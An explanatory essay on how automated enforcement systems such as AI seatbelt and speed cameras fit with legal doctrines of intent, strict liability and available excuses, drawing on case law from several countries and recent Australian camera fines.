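# Intent and Culpability in Automated Rule Enforcement

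## What automated enforcement does and what the law means by fault

Automated enforcement is the use of sensors or software to detect a breach of a rule and to start or impose a penalty, with or without human review. Speed cameras are a familiar example. Benefit agencies also use programs to compare what claimants declared with what employers reported, and some security firms use robots to patrol shopping malls. Criminal law usually makes punishment depend on fault, meaning what a person intended, knew or could have controlled. These systems record movements, speeds and mismatched figures, but seldom what anyone intended or knew.

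A mother from Perth, Western Australia, was driving home from Dunsborough when a roadside camera photographed her daughter with the seatbelt tucked under her arm. The mother was fined A$550 and lost eight demerit points, two-thirds of her total. Kirk's *Drivers lose licences after AI road safety cameras detect passengers* reports that the mother, Lisa, said she had buckled the belt correctly before setting off and did not know that her daughter, who is neurodivergent, had moved it. She could hardly have slammed on the brakes on a busy freeway to fix it. A state government spokesman replied that the law is clear and that responsibility stays with the driver.

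That fine raises three questions: did it happen, who did it, and is that person to blame? The photograph showed that the belt was out of place, and Lisa does not dispute that. Her daughter moved the belt, but the law holds the driver responsible for passengers. The photograph does not show what Lisa knew or could have done, so it cannot establish whether she is to blame. Much of the trouble with automated enforcement comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

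### From a rule to a penalty

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. Surveillance ends with a finding that a crime may have occurred. Analysis includes identifying a suspect and deciding guilt, with a trial if there is one, and action carries out the sentence. This scheme has to cover all of criminal justice, but a fine sent by post is easier to follow in smaller steps.

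Before a camera can enforce a rule, someone has to turn the rule into something measurable. The WA Government's public guide, *Safety cameras*, says that any glance away from the road of two seconds or longer is risky. The offence, however, is having a phone in the hand or resting on any part of the body, even in stationary traffic. Substituting the phone's position for the driver's attention is sensible enough, since a camera can photograph a phone on a lap, but the offence then covers a driver who forgot the phone was there and not one who stares at a billboard for five seconds. Officials also have to set tolerances. Red-light cameras often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and *Mechanical Law Enforcement* (Cooper, 2010) reported that British police guidelines suggested a speeding ticket from ten per cent plus 2 mph over the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 zone. These tolerances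 partly replace the leniency of individual officers, but they are fixed in advance and apply to everyone.

The next step is the flag, a signal that a breach may have occurred, before anyone has decided that it did. In Western Australia, AI software checks every image and permanently deletes those with no suspected offence. At least two human adjudicators independently review each remaining image before the state decides whether to issue an infringement. An October 2026 announcement by the West Midlands Combined Authority, *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning*, reported that an AI camera trial in the English Midlands had flagged almost 19,000 images in two weeks. The headline called them violations, although an image counts as an offence only once someone with the authority to do so has decided that it shows one. Flags can also be plainly wrong, as in the episode behind Carscoops'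 *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026), and an error like that can be dismissed without considering intent.

Someone must also link the act to a person. A number plate identifies the registered keeper, who may not have been driving. British police write to the keeper and demand the driver's name. When Cooper was writing, failure to comply carried six penalty points, compared with three for speeding. In the Northumbria police area, the envelope also contained a leaflet with the words "You broke the law!" and a description of the driving as "an incredibly stupid thing to do". Keepers received this criticism of their character before the police knew who had been driving, when the camera had shown only that the car was speeding.

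Determining fault is the step that automated systems most often skip. Hartzog and colleagues describe a red-light camera system whose analysis consists of looking up the plate to find the registered owner's address, after which it prints and mails a ticket. They define analysis as the stage that decides guilt or innocence, but the lookup can establish only who owns the car.

The law often allows punishment without proof of intent. British prosecutors don't have to prove a guilty mind for speeding, so a driver who exceeds the limit unknowingly is as liable as one who does so deliberately. There is a fair case for this approach. The authorities processed just under two million speeding offences in 2004, 91 per cent of them detected by cameras, and could not feasibly have investigated what each driver was thinking. Cooper also grants that cameras take no account of race, age or gender, which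 cannot be guaranteed of every police officer. Hartzog and colleagues reply that legislators wrote many laws assuming that officers would enforce them inconsistently and with some discretion. They recommend keeping human judgement, though slow, in another part of any process that automation speeds up. The two positions are partly compatible, because cameras can detect all speeding cars on the same basis and a person can then consider why each driver was speeding.

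Penalties mostly follow a tariff. The guidelines Cooper describes offered a speed awareness course in place of points to drivers doing up to ten per cent plus 6 mph over the limit (39 mph in a 30 mph zone), provided they had not taken one in the previous three years. Neither condition depends on why the person was speeding. The tariff can also apply separately to each detection. Tom, another of the drivers in Kirk's report, received seven fines for the same offence after detections on a single day. He did not ask for sympathy, but said that a police officer would have stopped him the first time and he would then have changed his behaviour. The state says it can waive later fines where the camera caught the driver again before the first notice arrived.

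Finally, the person may contest the result. Western Australia offers a free review. Cooper observed that alleged offenders in Britain commonly went from the offence to its conclusion without any real human contact, and he proposed enclosing a simple form on which drivers could describe the circumstances. Research on policing suggests that people who get to tell their side are more willing to accept the outcome as fair. But a hearing has limited effect when the law does not consider the driver's reasons. Cooper concedes that almost none of the excuses would change anyone's legal liability, though some might persuade an official to drop the case.

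### The act and the state of mind

Lawyers call the mental element of an offence mens rea. The most convenient terms for it come from the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures to adapt, published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. From most to least culpable, the Code's four terms are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. They were meant to replace older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) says the Code's culpability provisions have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of it.

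Under UMKC School of Law's text of the *Model Penal Code*, a person can be guilty only if their conduct includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something they were physically capable of doing. Reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep are not voluntary acts. Western Australia has its own criminal law, but a lawyer trained on the Code would begin Lisa's case by asking whether a driver in moving traffic could have straightened the belt.

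The same act can be done with different states of mind. If a shopper leaves a shop with a boxed toy they haven't paid for, the alarm at the door makes the same noise whatever they were thinking.

A shopper who hid the box under a coat to take it without paying acted purposely, because that was the shopper's "conscious object." This is ordinary shoplifting. Theft under the Code requires a purpose to deprive the owner, which this shopper had.

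Suppose instead that the shopper finds the box at the exit, realises that it never went through the till, and walks on so as not to miss a bus. The shopper then acts with knowledge, which the Code defines as awareness that the circumstances exist or, where a result is at issue, that it is practically certain to follow. The shopper's aim is to catch the bus, and the shop's loss is a side effect the shopper has noticed. A prosecutor would argue, probably with success, that by then the shopper also meant to keep the toy, but that further inference needs its own support.

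Recklessness means that a person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". An example is a shopper who hears no sound from the self-checkout scanner, suspects that a toy has not registered, and leaves without looking at the screen. A negligent shopper never suspects a problem that anyone taking reasonable care would have noticed, such as an unpaid box in plain view on the lower rack of the trolley. For both states, the Code also requires the lapse to be a *gross* deviation from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done. A tired parent who overlooks one small item has probably not reached even negligence, the lowest level of fault. Many of the people whom automated systems catch must be in the same position.

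Theft requires purpose, so the reckless shopper and the negligent shopper are not thieves. Other offences require less. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness by default, so negligence is not enough. Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one.

In the last case, a three-year-old walks out hugging the box. The child wanted the toy and carried it off on purpose, in the everyday sense and arguably in the Code's as well. But the child lacks capacity, the ability to understand and control one's conduct well enough to be answerable for it. Capacity is separate from the four mental states, so a detector that identified intentions perfectly would still wrongly treat the child as culpable. If the child had dropped the toy into the pram and a parent had wheeled it out, the detector would also have to deal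 with the fact that the parent who took the toy through the door didn't know it was there.

An excuse is a reason why someone who broke a rule is not to blame. The most common is a mistake, as when the shopper thinks a partner has already paid. Under the Code, a mistake is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. Even a silly belief is therefore a defence to theft if the shopper really held it, but a grossly careless belief is no defence to an offence of negligence. The Code excuses mistakes about the law itself much less readily. Its main exceptions cover a law that had not been published or made reasonably available, and reasonable reliance on an official statement that later proved wrong, such as a grant of permission or an interpretation by the body in charge. The accused must prove these exceptions on the balance of probabilities.

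### Crimes, fines and repayments

How much of this a state has to prove depends on the penalty it seeks. New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a section of that state's criminal code, closely follows the Model Penal Code. Murder, felonies and misdemeanors all require one of the four mental states, but a "violation", the lowest class of offence, may require none. Lawyers call this strict liability if the accused can still plead reasonable care, and absolute liability if not. For violations, the Model Penal Code generally drops the requirement of a voluntary act as well. So even an American court that followed the Code might never consider whether Lisa could have reached the belt.

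British social security law distinguishes between degrees of fault. Under section 111A of the *Social Security Administration Act 1992*, dishonestly making a false statement to obtain benefit is a crime. Section 115C, *Incorrect statements etc*, allows a civil penalty if a claimant negligently gave wrong information and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it, and an overpayment resulted. *Civil Penalties for benefit overpayments*, a guide for claimants by the charity Turn2us, gives the penalty as £50, charged once for each overpayment of at least £65.01. The agency adds it to the sum it is recovering. A claimant who carelessly misreports a month's wages and promptly corrects the error may therefore have to repay the money but does not owe the penalty.

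European Union law draws the same line for money from the EU budget. Under Regulation 2988/95 (EUR-Lex, 1995), withdrawing a wrongly obtained advantage, with interest where the rules provide for it, is not a penalty, even when the recipient artificially created the conditions for getting the money. Administrative penalties are for intentional or negligent irregularities. They include fines, exclusion from future advantages and additional payments. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, any additional payment may not exceed what deterrence strictly requires.

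Administrative fines differ in how much fault they require. The EU's version requires at least negligence, while a New Hampshire violation may require nothing beyond the breach. A demand for repayment isn't called a penalty, but repaying several thousand pounds can hurt a household far more than a £50 penalty. The law still requires less fault for repayment, on the reasoning that the claimant was never entitled to the money, which holds only if there was an overpayment.

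Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and used the result to issue welfare debts, many for money that nobody owed. On 30 November 2026, the day before four fixed cameras in Perth were due to start issuing fines and demerit points, a campaign called the Seatbelt Advocacy Group likened the cameras to that scheme. 6PR's *'Robodebt on wheels'* (2026) reported the charge that they penalise innocent drivers. The comparison is slightly inaccurate, because Robodebt went wrong over whether people had been overpaid at all, whereas Lisa's daughter did move the belt. Lisa objects that the state imposed a punishment as if it were collecting a repayment, for which it is enough that the event happened.

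## Offences that need no guilty mind, and the excuses that remain

To prove speeding, a prosecutor needs the speed of the car, the limit on that stretch of road and the name of the driver. A camera measures the speed, the limit is public record, and the registered keeper usually supplies the name. The driver's state of mind is irrelevant to liability. Cooper points out that the weather, the hour and the absence of other traffic are irrelevant too. Such offences suit automated enforcement because a device can measure, or a database can hold, nearly everything the prosecution must prove. Theft from a shop is harder to automate because someone would still have to show what the shopper intended.

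Such offences are much older than cameras. In *R v Woodrow* (1846), an English court upheld a tobacco dealer's conviction for selling adulterated stock, although the dealer did not know it was adulterated, and added that a smaller penalty would be appropriate. The Australian Law Reform Commission's issues paper *Strict and Absolute Liability* (2019) calls the case a landmark. Over the following decades, the British Parliament created many more such offences to protect people from the hazards of industry and mass-produced goods.

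### Three classes of offence

The clearest classification of these offences comes from a pollution case in Ontario. The city of Sault Ste. Marie had hired a contractor to dispose of its garbage. The contractor covered some freshwater springs and piled garbage on top of them to within twenty feet of a creek, polluting the water. After a court convicted the contractor, prosecutors charged the city too. Four lower courts reached four different results: an acquittal, a conviction, a quashed conviction and an order for a new trial.

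The case then reached the Supreme Court of Canada, as *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). Justice Dickson, writing for the whole court, complained that judges had too often seen only two options, full proof of a guilty mind or no inquiry into fault at all. He recognised three classes of offence:

- **Full mens rea.** The prosecution must prove a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. True crimes belong here.
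- **Strict liability.** The prosecution proves only the act, beyond reasonable doubt. The accused can then escape by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that they took all reasonable care or reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent.
- **Absolute liability.** The act is enough, and someone who was entirely without fault is guilty all the same.

Dickson treated regulatory offences, such as those covering pollution, impure food and traffic, as strict liability offences unless the legislature had clearly chosen otherwise. The city had never tried to show that it took reasonable care, so the court ordered a new trial to give it the chance.

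British writers often use "strict" for both classes of offence that dispense with mens rea, which causes confusion. Cooper calls speeding a strict liability offence, but his version makes no allowance for inadvertence, so it seems closer to what Dickson meant by absolute liability.

The difference decided an Ontario speeding case, *R v Hickey* (1976), which Dickson discusses. The driver said he had trusted his speedometer, and a police officer who tested it at the roadside found it faulty. One court set the conviction aside because the mistake was honest and reasonable. The Court of Appeal restored the conviction, holding that speeding was an offence of absolute liability, to which a reasonable mistake is no defence. Dickson remarked that the appeal judges gave no reasons for putting speeding in that class.

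Dickson took much of his middle class of offences from Australia. In *Proudman v Dayman* (1941), Annie Proudman had let a man named Hawke drive a car on a South Australian road when he had no current licence. Justice Dixon of the High Court of Australia said that an honest and reasonable belief in facts that would make the act innocent is generally an excuse, but that the presumption in favour of this excuse is weak where a statute deals with police, health or safety. Proudman still lost, because the judges did not think she had reasonable grounds for believing that Hawke was licensed. Dixon doubted that she had thought about it at all.

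Defendants get more protection when the charge is more serious. He Kaw Teh flew from Kuala Lumpur to Melbourne in 1982 with 2.788 kg of heroin in the false bottom of his bag, according to the case summary *He Kaw Teh v The Queen*. The High Court held in 1985 that the prosecution had to prove a guilty mind. Chief Justice Gibbs thought it unlikely that Parliament meant to impose such grave consequences on a person who neither intended to do wrong nor knew that he was doing so. In *CTM v The Queen* (2008), the court again looked for clear words in the statute before allowing someone to be convicted of a serious offence despite an honest and reasonable mistake.

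In Canada, the accused must prove reasonable care or a reasonable mistake, whereas in Australia, the prosecution generally has to disprove a reasonable mistake once there is some evidence of one. This difference could decide the case when a driver has little evidence beyond their own account.

English judges reached a similar starting point without adopting the middle class of offences. Stephanie Sweet, a schoolteacher, rented a farmhouse outside Oxford and let rooms in it, visiting occasionally to collect her letters and the rent. Police found cannabis there while she was away. The prosecutor conceded that she had known nothing about it, but magistrates still fined her £25 for being "concerned in the management" of premises used for smoking the drug. The House of Lords quashed the conviction in *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), holding that mens rea is an ingredient of every offence unless there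 is some reason to hold otherwise. A later House of Lords judgment, excerpted in vLex's *B. (A Minor) v DPP*, repeats the presumption that a statute which does not mention a mental element still requires one unless Parliament indicated the contrary, expressly or by necessary implication.

In all three countries, the protection is strongest for a heroin charge and weakest for a traffic ticket. That order is defensible, but it leaves the least protection for the offences that machines detect most often.

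### The case for punishing without fault

The argument is roughly as follows. There are too many petty breaches for anyone to examine the offender's state of mind in each. The penalties are small and a conviction carries little disgrace, so an occasional injustice does limited harm. People who know that no excuse will help them take more care, which saves lives. On this view, the gain is worth punishing a few blameless people.

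Versions of this appear in Dickson's judgment and in a list by the law professor Richard Singer, which the ALRC reproduces. Singer also lists the point that legislatures intended to create these offences and have the power to do so. That gives a judge a reason to apply the statute, but it doesn't help a legislature decide whether the statute was a good idea.

Queensland's cameras have produced more than 130,000 seatbelt notices since November 2021, according to *Harnessing AI* (Brown and Raj, 2025), and the state's magistrates could hardly hear every driver's explanation. Such numbers seem to strengthen the case for strict liability, but the government that installs the cameras largely determines how many cases there will be. The ALRC's final report sets out an Australian Senate committee's principles, including that legislators should not impose strict liability for mere administrative convenience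 or solely to save resources.

Dickson thought the argument had little force. He wrote that courts already hear evidence of care when they choose a sentence, so they might as well hear it when they decide guilt. He added that traffic laws in Alberta and Manitoba let a judge dismiss a charge when the breach was an accident that reasonable care could not have prevented. His first reply works well for a city on trial for pollution but less well for a fixed penalty, because nobody sentences the driver and the state would have to create a hearing.

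Justice Galligan had a better answer in *Hickey*, before the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. He said the defence should not unreasonably burden prosecutors or courts if the driver must prove the mistake. Most drivers have no evidence of a broken speedometer, so they would presumably pay the fine.

The remaining problem is false excuses. An Ontario court warned that a regulatory statute would become a "legislative sieve" if the accused could escape by denying any evil intent. A form posted to two million drivers would produce many invented emergencies, and nobody could cross-examine the drivers who wrote them. An official can, however, ask for a repair bill or a hospital letter. That would exclude some honest people who kept no paperwork, but fewer than a rule that accepts no excuses.

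The claim that penalties are small is less true than it once was. In 1933, the American scholar Francis Sayre accepted liability without fault where the penalty was slight, and gave a maximum fine of $25 as his example. By 1978, Dickson noted, fines for regulatory offences could run to thousands of dollars, and a second conviction could lead to prison. Brown and Raj put Queensland's seatbelt fine at A$1,251 plus four demerit points. The Senate committee's principles would rule out imprisonment for strict liability offences and cap fines at 60 penalty units. The government adjusts the value of a unit over time, but 60 federal units come to well over A$10,000, so Queensland's fine is far below the cap.

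A limit on each fine also doesn't limit how many fines a person receives, and near-total detection makes repeated fines likely. Suppose a commuter passes 20 cameras a day on 250 working days a year, and drifts over the enforcement threshold once in every thousand passes. Few people drive that carefully, yet over 5,000 passes the commuter still collects about five tickets a year. At three penalty points each, that makes fifteen points, and British drivers normally lose their licence at twelve points within three years. If the cameras caught only one lapse in fifty, the same driver would get one ticket a decade.

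Another of the Senate committee's principles is that strict liability is inappropriate where a scheme is so complex that breaches are virtually guaranteed. Speed limits are simple, but most people cannot stay perfectly attentive over 5,000 passes, and the legislators who set the old penalties could assume that most lapses would go unnoticed.

Stigma is harder to judge. Dickson rejected the claim that regulatory convictions carry no stigma. He pointed out that the accused loses time, pays lawyers, goes through a criminal trial and suffers "the opprobrium of conviction". His points apply more to a company on trial for pollution than to a motorist paying by post, and few people think much less of a neighbour who has had a speeding ticket. But police forces can't rely on speeding tickets carrying little stigma if they also send out leaflets like the Northumbrian one that called the driving incredibly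 stupid.

English-derived law gives the most weight to deterrence. In 1984 the Privy Council in London, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal, ruled that a concern for public safety alone is not enough to displace the presumption of mens rea. According to the summary *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v A-G of Hong Kong*, strict liability must also promote the statute's aims "by encouraging greater vigilance". Dickson doubted that absolute liability does this. He asked whether someone who already takes every reasonable precaution would take more on learning that precautions are no defence, and he wrote that there was no evidence that absolute liability leads to a higher standard of care.

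Supporters of cameras have some impressive evidence. *Automated Speed Enforcement in the U.S.* (Rodier, Shaheen and Cavanagh, 2007) reviewed studies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Average speeds generally fell by 2 to 15 per cent and crashes by 9 to 50 per cent, and many of the studies found the largest effects on crashes that injured or killed someone. One study in British Columbia estimated that avoiding deaths and injuries saved more than 38 million Canadian dollars a year.

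The range is wide partly because the studies vary in quality. Authorities tend to put cameras where crashes have recently been frequent, and crashes often fall after an unlucky year, with or without a camera. A study that ignores this effect, known as regression to the mean, will overstate the camera's benefit. On one German motorway, deaths fell from seven or eight a year to one, but the study used only a before-and-after comparison.

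Better-controlled studies still found benefits. A study of 64 sites in Norway, which allowed for general trends and regression to the mean, found 20 per cent fewer injury accidents. A similar study of 49 sites in Cambridgeshire, using twelve years of data, found a fall of 45.7 per cent. Roads, cars and cameras have changed since then, so the exact percentages may not carry over, but the effect is unlikely to have vanished.

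The studies in the review compare roads before and after cameras arrived, or roads with and without them. They do not compare a system that accepts reasonable excuses with one that refuses them, so they do not settle the argument about fault. It is quite possible that cameras save lives because drivers expect to be caught, and that excusing a driver with a faulty speedometer would not make roads less safe.

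An episode in Pasadena, California, fits that reading. The city could only send the owner a notice, which had no legal force unless the owner responded. Owners ignored about 16 per cent of the notices at first and roughly 40 per cent by the end, as they realised that responding was voluntary. Rodier and colleagues use the episode to explain the programme's costs, but it also suggests that compliance depends heavily on people believing that ignoring a notice has consequences.

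Prosecuting counsel in *Sweet v Parsley* defended strict liability by comparing the law to a fishing net. He argued that a large mesh lets the guilty through, so a fine mesh is better, "since the court can give the innocent an absolute discharge", which is a conviction without punishment. The argument has some merit as long as somebody reviews the cases to identify the innocent. A camera scheme lets very few breaches through, but most drivers pay the penalty without appearing before a magistrate who could grant a discharge.

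Lord Reid warned in the same case that every manifestly unjust conviction that becomes known tends to undermine public confidence in the law, as quoted in the summary *Mens Rea essential element of statutory Offence*.

### Drivers who wanted a hearing

Helen Wells studied British drivers' views of speed cameras in *Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop* (2008). She began with internet forums, then ran six focus groups with 29 drivers in all: two groups of convicted drivers, two of professional drivers, one of new drivers and one of experienced drivers. She also sat in on 20 sessions of a speed awareness course.

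Many of the drivers complained that the cameras were too impartial and too consistent. They wanted someone, preferably a police officer with the discretion to let them off, to acknowledge them as individuals and take account of the circumstances. They assumed an officer would judge how dangerous the driving had been and charge only those who posed a serious danger.

The drivers had been caught speeding, so a sceptic may discount their complaint. They also imagined a perceptive and fair-minded officer, whereas real officers may be tired or prejudiced, and twenty-nine people cannot show what motorists in general believe. But the complaint is more specific than a dislike of being caught. In a passage that Cooper quotes, Wells argues that people judge such a system by whether it seems "to criminalize the 'right' people" rather than by how accurately it detects offences. If so, making the camera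 more accurate will not answer the complaint.

The form that Cooper proposed would at least let these drivers explain themselves. An explanation could change the outcome only if the law accepts it as an excuse, and there are four main kinds it might accept.

### The involuntary act

Even where the prosecution need not prove mens rea, courts have usually required that the accused did something. In *Sweet v Parsley*, counsel for the prosecution accepted that mechanical defects, epileptic fits, bees and wasps had provided defences to dangerous driving, because the accused could not then be said to be driving. Brown and Raj state a similar requirement for Australia, where only voluntary conduct can attract criminal liability.

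The usual English authority is *Hill v Baxter* (1958). A driver went past a halt sign, hit another car and said he remembered nothing about it. The judges accepted that a man who has a stroke or an epileptic fit may be at the wheel without driving. They ruled against this driver because he had only his own word as evidence, and he might have fallen asleep. Someone who dozes off is not driving voluntarily at the moment of the crash, but is still to blame for driving on while drowsy.

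A roadside camera can rarely show whether a speeding driver was conscious. Unless it happens to catch a slumped head, its photograph of a car doing 58 in a 40 zone looks the same either way. Equipment inside the car could do better. A log showing several seconds without steering or braking, or a cabin camera recording of a convulsion, would have given the driver in *Hill v Baxter* the kind of supporting evidence he lacked.

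Neither device would show what happened earlier. If a doctor had told the driver not to drive, or the driver had skipped prescribed medication, a court might find the driver at fault for deciding to set out, even if the seizure was involuntary.

### Emergency

A parent who breaks the speed limit with a choking child in the back seat acts voluntarily and knows they are speeding. Their excuse is that obeying the limit would have been worse. Queensland's Criminal Code allows this excuse in a sudden or extraordinary emergency in which an ordinary person could not reasonably be expected to act otherwise.

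It is unclear how far the excuse reaches. Brown and Raj read the Code as excluding emergency and mistake for regulatory offences, but they also cite Queensland cases indicating that drivers may rely on these excuses against speeding charges. The answer seems to depend on whether a particular ticket counts as regulatory in the relevant sense, which a driver could hardly be expected to work out from a penalty notice.

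Sensors can pick up parts of an emergency. A microphone could record a child struggling to breathe, and location data could show that the car went straight to a hospital. It is harder to establish what else the driver could have done. The parent might have been two minutes from an ambulance station, or might have rung for help and learned that no ambulance was free. An official can ask about that afterwards and check hospital records. A system that had to decide from the photograph would need to guess, and if its guesses favoured drivers, people would soon learn that driving to a hospital cancels a fine.

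### Reasonable mistake

This excuse requires an actual belief and good grounds for it. The grounds can sometimes be observed. The officer in *Hickey* established that the speedometer was faulty, and a modern car could log its displayed speed and its position for comparison. A photograph taken on the day of the alleged offence could show a branch covering the speed limit sign. No device records the belief itself, but a court can often infer it from the grounds, since most people whose speedometer reads 50 believe they are doing 50.

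The greater limitation is that many people caught by cameras did not make a mistake in this sense. Brown and Raj explain that a driver relying on the common law defence in Australia must have considered whether the passenger's belt was on correctly and positively believed that it was. Merely assuming that the passenger would do the right thing is not enough. They suggest that even the silence of the seatbelt alarm might not suffice.

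Annie Proudman's case shows the same gap. She may never have wondered about Hawke's licence, and a person who has not thought about something has no belief about it for a court to assess. The law therefore excuses a driver who checked a faulty speedometer and believed it, but does not excuse one who was watching a cyclist and did not look at the speedometer, even though the second driver may have been paying more attention to safety.

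### Due diligence

A due diligence defence depends on what the accused did to prevent the breach, so it does not require a belief about the facts at the time. Dickson explained that if an employee of a company or city caused the breach, the employer must show that it had set up a proper system to prevent such breaches and had taken reasonable steps to make the system work. A haulage firm, for example, could produce records of speed limiters, driver training and disciplinary action.

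Dickson put the burden of proof on the accused because usually only the accused knows what precautions they took. He added that this was not unfair, since the alternative was absolute liability, which allows no defence. Human rights law limits how far states may reverse the burden in this way, but Dickson's practical point is strong. Most evidence of care comes from before the camera took its picture, so a better camera would not capture it.

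The defence favours those who keep records. A haulage firm has a compliance file, but a father who checked three seatbelts before leaving home has only his word. Cars could record when each belt was fastened, but the record wouldn't show whether a belt was tucked under an arm, and a driver might reasonably object to carrying a recorder in case they later need a defence.

Brown and Raj report that Australia's High Court has not decided whether due diligence is a defence at common law. The Australian Capital Territory and the Northern Territory have adopted the defence by statute for regulatory offences, with the burden on the accused. Brown and Raj want Queensland to adopt it for the rule that drivers must ensure their passengers are properly belted. A driver who checked the belts before setting off and noticed nothing wrong afterwards would then have a complete defence.

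Their proposal rests on control, which also mattered to Dickson. He quoted the English judge Patrick Devlin, who accepted that punishing people for their employees' acts, or for defects in their business arrangements, can make them manage better. But Devlin said that if the accused could not reasonably have influenced the person who committed the act, the law is merely "pouncing on the most convenient victim." A number plate database makes it very easy to identify such a victim.

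### France's right to error

These excuses all depend on someone producing evidence after a machine or an official has made an accusation, and in Canada the accused must also prove the excuse. In August 2018 France adopted a different approach for dealings between the public and the administration, called the *droit à l'erreur*, or right to error. A person who breaks a rule for the first time, or makes a factual mistake when declaring their circumstances, avoids the administrative penalty if they correct the error, either on their own initiative or by a deadline the administration sets after pointing it out.

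The administration can still punish fraud or bad faith without offering a chance to correct the record. The statute defines bad faith as deliberately disregarding a rule, and in a dispute the administration has to prove it, so a claimant who enters net pay in the box for gross pay does not have to prove that the mistake was honest.

This arrangement suits automated administration because software can grant the leniency without inferring a state of mind. It only has to check whether the agency has recorded a previous breach and whether the person corrected the declaration in time. Officials need to investigate intent only if they want to impose the penalty anyway, and then they need evidence of it.

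The right spares people the penalty but does not let them keep money they were never owed. It covers only a first breach, so someone with irregular wages who honestly misunderstands the same form twice may lose its protection. The statute also excludes penalties that EU law requires, penalties under contracts, and penalties that regulators impose on the professionals they supervise.

A further exclusion covers breaches of rules that directly protect public health, the environment or the safety of people and property. This would exclude speeding, which in France is in any case a criminal matter rather than an administrative one. The right to error therefore does not protect a French driver caught by a speed camera for the first time in thirty years.

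## Drivers and owners fined for what someone else did

A number plate identifies a car and not its driver, so legislatures have to choose who is liable for the offence. Most use one of two methods. The first, owner liability, holds the registered owner responsible, though most versions let the owner avoid liability by naming another driver. The second, used in Britain, requires the owner to name the driver and punishes a refusal. Motorists challenged both methods at the European Court of Human Rights and lost.

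### Why the owner has to answer

*Falk v the Netherlands* (2004) began when someone driving Mr Falk's car failed to give way to a pedestrian at a crossing. The Dutch authorities fined Falk, who said he had not been at the wheel. Dutch law is stricter than most because naming the driver does not release the owner from the fine. Falk argued that the rule violated the presumption of innocence.

The court dismissed his complaint as manifestly ill-founded. It reasoned that every legal system uses presumptions, and that states may use them against an accused person if they keep them within reasonable limits and leave room for a defence. The Netherlands had good grounds for this presumption, since many drivers would otherwise go unpunished and tracing each of them would overload the courts. Falk could also take the fine to a judge with full power to review it. To avoid it, he had to show that someone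 had used the car against his will and that he could not reasonably have prevented this. An owner who lends the car to a careless friend has no such defence, and has to recover the money from the friend.

The British method came before the court in *O'Halloran and Francis v the United Kingdom* (2007). Cameras had caught Gerard O'Halloran's car at 69 mph under a temporary limit of 40, and Idris Francis's car at 47 mph in a 30 zone. O'Halloran admitted that he had been driving, then tried unsuccessfully to keep the admission out of his trial. Francis refused to say who had been driving. Magistrates fined O'Halloran £100 for speeding and Francis £750 for that refusal.

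Both men said that the state had forced them to incriminate themselves. The judges accepted that the compulsion was direct, but decided by fifteen votes to two that the trials were fair. They held that people who choose to keep and drive cars accept certain obligations, because cars can cause grave injury. The police could ask only who was driving, and prosecutors still had to prove the speeding itself. An owner who did not know who was driving, and could not have found out with reasonable diligence, committed no offence. Judge Pavlovschi, dissenting, thought that if so many people break a speed limit, there is probably something wrong with the limit.

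Both judgments rest on the owner's control of the car. Owners decide who gets the keys and can usually find out who had them, so it is fair to expect an answer from them. Neither case concerned a driver fined for something a passenger did during a journey, which now happens on a large scale in Australia. The European court has no authority there, but its reasoning suggests asking how much control the driver had, and whether the Australian rules let a driver who had none escape the fine.

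### How a seatbelt camera works

Queensland was the first place in the world to use cameras for both phone and seatbelt offences, according to Brown and Raj. The cameras need a very short exposure to avoid blurring a moving car, which lets in little light, so they illuminate the car with infrared and produce greyscale images. Materials reflect infrared differently from visible light, so a dark jacket can look very bright.

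The law requires three images of each vehicle. One shows the number plate, another is taken at a shallow angle to show the driver's head and upper body, and a steeper one shows the driver's lap. Brown and Raj presume that the designers were mainly thinking of drivers with phones. The front passenger often appears in the same images, but less clearly, and glare can hide part of the seat belt. Brown and Raj base their criticism of image quality largely on pictures that drivers posted online. These are probably worse than average, since people with a clear photograph of their own offence have less reason to publish it. Still, researchers in Turkey testing a similar system excluded all images taken between noon and 3 p.m. because of reflected sunlight.

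Software then flags images that may show an offence. Brown and Raj assume that it looks for the parallel edges of a belt running from the shoulder to the opposite hip. A scarf, long hair or a shirt of similar material can hide those edges. Pregnancy, short stature or a large chest can change the angle of a belt that the passenger is wearing properly.

The Queensland system has no published error rate. Studies of comparable systems abroad report accuracy between 91.9 and 98.9 per cent, and an average false infringement rate of 6.4 per cent. Even at these rates, false flags could outnumber correct ones, because most people wear their belts. Campaigners quoted by 6PR put compliance in Western Australia at 98 per cent. At that level, 200 of every 10,000 people passing a camera would be breaking the rule. If the software wrongly flagged 6.4 per cent of the other 9,800, it would produce about 630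 false flags and at most 200 correct ones. The systems in use may be much more accurate than that, but even a small error rate would leave human reviewers with many false flags to catch.

In Queensland, the company that supplies the cameras also carries out the first human review. In Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), Michael Berkman, a member of parliament, asked the transport minister for the rates of false positives and false negatives, and for the "business rules" officials use to decide whether an image shows an offence. The minister supplied neither and referred the question to the Treasurer. Victoria also uses such cameras, and the Victorian Auditor-General's Office found in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* that the responsible department could do more to verify its supplier's performance data independently.

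Brown and Raj claim that, under the unpublished rules, a reviewer who cannot see the belt going over the passenger's shoulder deems it to be under the arm, even when it is not visible there either. They cite no document for this, and the claim is hard to check while the rules remain secret. If they are right, a driver could have to pay A$1,251 because a passenger's scarf covered a correctly worn belt.

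The notice then goes to the registered owner, who can pay the fine, name another driver or go to court. By this stage the state has linked a passenger's belt to a car, the car to its owner and the owner to a driver. The passenger does not receive a notice, even though they may be the only person who knew where the belt was.

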